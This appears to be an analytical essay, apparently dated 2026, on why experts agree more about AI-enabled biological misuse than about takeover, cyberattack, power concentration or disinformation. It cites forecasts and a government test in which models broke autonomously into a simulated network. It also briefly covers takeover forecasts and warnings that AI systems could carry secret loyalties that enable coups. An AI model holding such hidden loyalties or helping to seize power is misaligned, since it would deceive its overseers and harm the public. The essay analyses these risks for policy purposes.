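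Several prominent people have become more worried. Bengio and Hinton once thought the danger was remote but changed their minds after seeing what language models could do. Carlsmith at least doubled his estimate of the risk within about a year. After hearing Christiano speak, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who already took the risk seriously, wrote that transformative events might be months away.

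LeCun's published estimate had not changed as of early 2026, and he has called the idea of AI dominating humans "preposterously ridiculous". Kapoor's signature on the DNA-screening letter does not show that he changed his mind.

Christiano's forecast can be tested soon, but the absence of a takeover would be only weak evidence against it. If development continues at full speed and no takeover has happened by November 2029, a sceptic who had put the chance of takeover at 1 per cent would have given that outcome a probability of 99 per cent, while Christiano would have given it 50 per cent. The evidence would therefore favour the sceptic by only about two to one.

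## Why biological misuse draws more agreement than other risks

Experts agree more on what to do about biological misuse than about other catastrophic AI risks. The evidence doesn't show that more researchers are concerned about it, or that forecasters think it the most likely disaster. Many people call it the most widely accepted catastrophic AI risk because even experts who doubt that AI systems will ever seek power can accept that a person might use one to help make a biological weapon.

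### Where biology leads

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, more researchers were seriously concerned about false information than about dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.

Agreement on probability is harder to judge. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in an online discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, that superforecasters and specialists have so far been "relatively aligned" on AI's contribution to biological and cyber risk. In the institute's adversarial collaboration on existential catastrophe, however, the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. Biological misuse therefore seems to draw more agreement than AI takeover, but no more than cyberattacks.

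Even the greater agreement on biological misuse has limits. Two groups can have similar medians while their members disagree widely. Before the Active Site laboratory trial, for example, members' forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak differed by a factor of 200 or more. On extinction, experts and superforecasters disagreed more about engineered pathogens than about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the biological-risk experts' estimate of extinction from an engineered pathogen was 100 times the superforecasters', while experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on extinction from AI.

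Forecasters on the LEAP panel didn't rank biology first either. They thought infrastructure errors and cyberattacks were more likely than deliberate weaponisation to cause a major event. The University of Queensland (2026), which helped run the Delphi study, summarised the top priorities of the study's experts as AI cyberattacks, weapons development, competitive pressures and governance failures.

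Company leaders may agree about biological risk far more than the researchers in the London survey did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published the month after the June 2026 letter on DNA screening, reports that almost every AI leader its journalists ask in private says a fast-spreading pathogen worries them most. But Axios doesn't give the number of leaders or identify them, and it describes the scenario as plausible, not likely. It also supports the leaders' fear with the Delphi panel's 12 per cent estimate for weapons, although that category includes cyberattacks.

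Experts agree more about biological misuse than about other AI risks, most clearly on the remedy. The June 2026 letter united more people who usually disagree behind one specific rule than any other prominent letter since 2023, and biosecurity specialists tend to support controls on synthetic DNA too. There is therefore good evidence that experts agree something should be done about the supply of DNA, but much weaker evidence that they agree AI will probably cause an epidemic.

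### Cyberattack

A catastrophic cyberattack would use AI to break into computer systems that many people depend on and cause harm on a very large scale. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack that shuts down hospitals, blacks out cities and disrupts core government systems. Experts now have little reason to doubt that AI can carry out the break-in.

The strongest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and, unlike the institute's earlier networks, no planted weakness for models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 78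 per cent, because a model with that rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

The attacks were also cheap. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. A model had first broken into the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

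The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards and had no security team watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. So the test doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

The evidence of AI's cyber ability is still more direct than the evidence for biology. Breaking into a simulated network is very similar to breaking into a real one, and the models did all the work themselves. No laboratory trial can safely include the last stages of a biological attack, and in the Active Site trial, AI gave novices no significant advantage even on harmless tasks. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human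 intervention. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the tests, and the institute thinks the results support this rating for both models.

Experts disagree about whether such attacks could kill large numbers of people. Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford and the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks hackers can cause "mayhem, but not mass casualties" in most sectors. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, he cites the August 2023 failure of Britain's air traffic control system. Airlines cancelled huge numbers of flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely. Similarly, trains should stop when signals fail. He makes an exception for healthcare, where a computer failure can interrupt treatment. In a comment for the University of Oxford (2025), he noted that early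 predictions of catastrophic cyber harm "have not come to pass".

*Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, an older essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar argument. People have predicted such a catastrophe since the mid-1990s, but no cyberattack has yet caused casualties and destruction on that scale. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of GovAI points out that NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, did $10 billion of damage. That is a tenth of the $100 billion that counted as catastrophic in the Delphi study.

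This record comes from a period when few people could carry out the most damaging attacks. Ciaran Martin himself says the digital world has been fairly safe partly because there are few capable attackers. A model that can break into a well-defended network for $168 threatens that protection, but a stopped train is still safe. AI is therefore more certain to increase the number of serious attacks than the number of deaths from each one. However, many simultaneous failures, especially of hospitals and their electricity supply, could be much more dangerous than past failures.

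In September, the journalist Alexander Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In late November, he reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the agency didn't think the tools gave them new capabilities. This fits the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which predicts faster, larger and more efficient attacks by people whose goals stay much the same. The agency does expect the targets to become more serious, and its *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

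AI has thus shown more ability in cyberattacks than in biological attacks, and people have used it more for cyberattacks. Someone who counts $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe could reasonably consider cyberattack the better-established risk, while someone who counts only events with a million deaths would have more reason to choose biology.

### Concentration of power

AI could concentrate power suddenly, through a coup, or slowly, as people lose their influence over the economy and government. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which summarises work from 2025, covers coups made possible by future AI systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. The researchers think that heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects would be most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

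Someone planning a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. A leader with AI systems loyal only to him or her would need fewer people. Forethought also warns that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve everyone, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to the most useful AI abilities. In each case the systems might do what their controllers wanted, so solving misalignment would not prevent the coup and might make it easier.

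Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work, money and consent. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI systems did most jobs better and more cheaply, less money would go to workers, who would then have less influence as consumers. A government that relied on taxing AI profits instead of its citizens' work would have less reason to represent them.

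This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions could lose business to one that didn't. Companies could use their profits from automation to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain rich while losing their say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and many people could no longer afford necessities. The researchers consider a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended it.

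Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that society would drift so passively, because Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. He suggests that workers might strike, voters might elect governments that restrict AI, and countries might choose different paths. He borrows a historian's comparison of technology to an open door that people can decide not to go through.

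Kulveit and colleagues anticipated resistance but argue that it would be hard to coordinate, because companies or countries that held back would fall behind those that didn't. Neither side has a close precedent to cite, since no earlier technology could replace human thinking across so many jobs. Jedlička's criticism weakens the claim that gradual disempowerment is the default outcome, but he also expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

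This leads to a dispute over whether concentration of power is an AI risk or a political one. Coups and dictatorships long predate AI, and the usual defences against them are political, such as independent courts, divided command of the armed forces and free elections. But by the same reasoning, biological terrorism would be a policing problem rather than an AI risk. In both cases, what matters is how much AI adds to the risk.

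The median LEAP expert expected about as many authoritarian governments among the ten largest economies in 2040 as now. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert saw a 5 per cent chance of at least three more if AI progress is rapid. Experts who expected more thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. They evidently see AI as a cause of authoritarianism, though politics would determine how people used it.

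Agreeing on a remedy for the misuse of AI to gain power is also harder partly because the people who might do it include heads of state and the leaders of AI companies, whose signatures give a joint statement much of its weight. Every government and company can condemn a terrorist who wants to start an epidemic. One expert in the Delphi study similarly said that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to gain from it. People also disagree about which power is excessive. For example, a government programme that its supporters see as national defence may look to its opponents like preparation for tyranny.

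### False information

False information covers several dangers, though surveys often treat it as one. Saeri and colleagues separated errors that AI systems spread by accident, disinformation that people spread on purpose, and the loss of a shared sense of what is real. In their panel, 22.1 per cent of experts put disinformation among their three main concerns, and 21.6 per cent put the loss of a shared reality there. A category combining these two would have drawn between 22 and 44 per cent of the experts, depending on how many had picked both, and might have overtaken weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice at 26.8 per cent.

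The panel's experts seem to expect a lot of serious damage from accidental false information, but to think it less likely than weapons and cyberattacks to cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, false information had an average severity of 3.44, almost the same as the 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks. But the experts gave it only a 12.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, compared with 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. Without catastrophic outcomes, the highest level on the scale, the average severity would be about 3.2 for false information and 3.1 for weapons and cyberattacks.

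Experts mainly disagree about whether false beliefs could lead to harm on a catastrophic scale. A false report could kill a million people only if people acted on it, for instance by starting a war or refusing protection during an epidemic, and other causes would nearly always contribute. In the LEAP survey, many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised messages to increase fraud, but fraud mainly costs people money.

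False information might instead make other disasters more likely. Jedlička describes a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and threats to security slowly combine until society collapses. The idea is plausible because people who don't trust any source of information would find it harder to respond to an emergency. But it would be very difficult to measure how much AI-made falsehoods contributed to the collapse, or to show beforehand that they would be the decisive cause. There is little evidence of a catastrophic effect partly because such an effect would be hard to detect.

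False information can be the most widely shared concern, yet there can still be less agreement that it would be catastrophic. Almost everyone has seen examples of it, so researchers readily believe that it will spread. A remedy would also require someone to decide which statements are false, and many people would distrust a government or company with that power.

### Why experts may agree more readily about biology

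It is easy to accept that some people would want to make biological weapons, since people tried to make them long before chatbots existed. This helps explain why experts agree more about biological misuse than about AI takeover. It can't explain why they also agree more about biological misuse than about cyberattacks, coups or disinformation, because people do those on purpose too. If malice were the main explanation, experts who see AI as just a tool would worry about those dangers about as much as about biological misuse. However, dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers did get the same score in the AI Impacts survey.

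Biology differs from other forms of misuse because past epidemics show how much harm a disease can do. COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people, so nobody can call a biological disaster of that size imaginary, which is what CSIS called a cyber catastrophe. It is less certain whether an attacker could make a disease that spreads as well. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes that the trade-off between lethality and contagiousness is very hard to get around. But people who doubt that an attacker would succeed can usually still agree on how bad a successful attack might be.

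A survey could test this explanation by asking the same experts to rank the causes of AI disasters with different death tolls. If the explanation is right, biology should rank higher as the death toll increases. Biology ranked low in the LEAP survey, which set the threshold at only 50 deaths. That result fits the explanation, but the same forecasters would also have to rank biology near the top for disasters that kill a million people. A cyberattack that killed many thousands of people would also test the explanation, because expert agreement about the risk of cyberattacks should then increase sharply.

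Researchers can also test AI's biological knowledge, whereas they can study a takeover only through partial signs. This may have persuaded some sceptics. But cyber ability is even easier to test, and the results are more alarming. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports that one AI safety expert warned of a "'Mythos' moment" for biology, a comparison with the Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in most software. The warning implies that biology hasn't yet had such a clear demonstration. In August 2026, Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on safeguards, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*).

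If test results were the main reason for the agreement, concern should rise and fall with them. The forecasters who saw the Active Site result did lower their median estimate. But the signatories of the June 2026 letter wanted compulsory screening despite mixed evidence, so their agreement apparently didn't depend on a positive test result.

Before AI became a concern, governments had also signed a treaty against biological weapons, and many DNA synthesis companies were already screening orders. Specialists could therefore add AI to plans they already had. In the RAND report, Owens describes nine measures that would, among other things, limit access to dangerous information and materials and detect misuse early. The report also treats preparation for epidemics as a deterrent, since an attack is less attractive if health authorities can contain it.

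Institutions alone can't explain why biological misuse draws more agreement than other risks, because cybersecurity has a much larger industry and its own government agencies. Institutions probably affect how people respond to a risk more than how much they worry about it. Comparing countries could test the institutional explanation. If it is right, experts who work where biosecurity agencies are weak should be less inclined to single out biology.

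Experts may agree largely because the proposed remedy, checking DNA orders, is fairly cheap and would impose few new duties on AI developers. Support would probably shrink if the rules fell on AI models or scientific research instead. There is a hint of this in the RAND report, which recommends protecting some of the biological tools and data that researchers use to develop medicines. Guerra wants tiered access so that legitimate scientists could use the most sensitive data, but Owens points out that limits on public access could slow research. The signatories would probably find it much harder to agree on a letter demanding compulsory limits on the biological abilities of new models.

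The known scale of epidemics and the low cost of screening seem to be the main reasons for the agreement. People with different views of AI share an idea of what an epidemic could do, and they can support screening without resolving their other disagreements. The fact that people readily accept human malice matters mainly when comparing biological misuse with AI takeover. The danger may still be serious, but for these reasons biological misuse could draw the most agreement without being the most probable risk.

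### Interests, funding and open models

Some sceptics attribute the agreement to a small network of funders and researchers, and there is some support for this view. Open Philanthropy funded both the AI Impacts survey and the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's argument, and several of the forecasting studies on biology involved the same people. Researchers who depend on the same foundation may choose similar questions and hesitate to call its priorities mistaken.

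But the same network has spent heavily on research into AI takeover, which remains far more controversial. Shared funding can help explain why researchers study both dangers, but not why more outsiders accept the biological one. The Delphi study had a different backer, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, didn't influence the analysis. Its experts also ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the top risks, though a bank has its own reasons to care about cybercrime and the category isn't specific to biology. A survey of randomly selected infectious-disease specialists with no connection to the AI safety foundations would be more informative. If they were much less concerned than the experts in existing panels, that would suggest the network explains much of the agreement.

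Companies may also want their products to seem powerful. In September 2026, Jetelina asked whether the latest warnings about AI were meant to raise the companies' value before they sold shares to the public, or to distract from their growing wealth and power. She thought the truth was probably somewhere in the middle. She was asking about warnings of human extinction in general, but the question also applies to biology. Unlike a warning about concentrated power, a warning about terrorists makes an AI system sound impressive and puts the blame on somebody else.

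However, some companies have accepted commercial costs. Owens reports that Anthropic doesn't offer protein design and other biological research abilities for general use in its most capable model, although these could be valuable to drug developers. This restriction is hard to explain as advertising alone, but it doesn't prove that the company's warnings are sincere. Anthropic described the danger in the same post that announced Claude had designed proteins to bind to 14 targets, so readers could take the warning as further evidence of the model's ability.

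The leaders' private remarks to Axios are only slightly better evidence, because talking to a journalist is still a chance to influence the press. Companies' internal records would be more useful. They would strongly support the commercial explanation if they showed that companies privately judged the biological risk to be negligible while warning about it in public, and would greatly weaken it if they showed that companies had delayed profitable releases because of biological tests that outsiders never saw.

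Critics also suspect that biological risk is a convenient argument against open models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. A company that sells access to a closed model can block dangerous requests or ban a user, but the developer of an open model can't do either once people have copies. If governments restricted open models because of biological weapons, closed companies would lose some of their cheapest competitors. Axios presents open models as a particular worry but acknowledges that the most advanced models are much more likely to help create something new.

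An argument can benefit a company and still be true, and developers do lose control over copies of open models in a way they don't with closed ones. A wish to restrict rivals also doesn't explain a focus on biology in particular. The NCSC has already linked cheap, capable open models to the rise in cyberattacks, so a company with that motive would have better evidence if it argued from cyber risk. Guerra, who works at a research organisation, is more worried about open biological tools and data, many of which come from universities, than about proprietary ones.

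The June 2026 letter gives this suspicion little support, because it contains no proposal to restrict open models and its signers include a senior executive of Meta, which has released many of its own models openly. Companies' reactions to a rule that required every developer to pass the same biological tests before release would be better evidence of their motives. Companies that mainly feared an epidemic should accept the rule even if it delayed their own products, while those that mainly wanted to hold back open competitors would be more likely to ask for exemptions for closed models.
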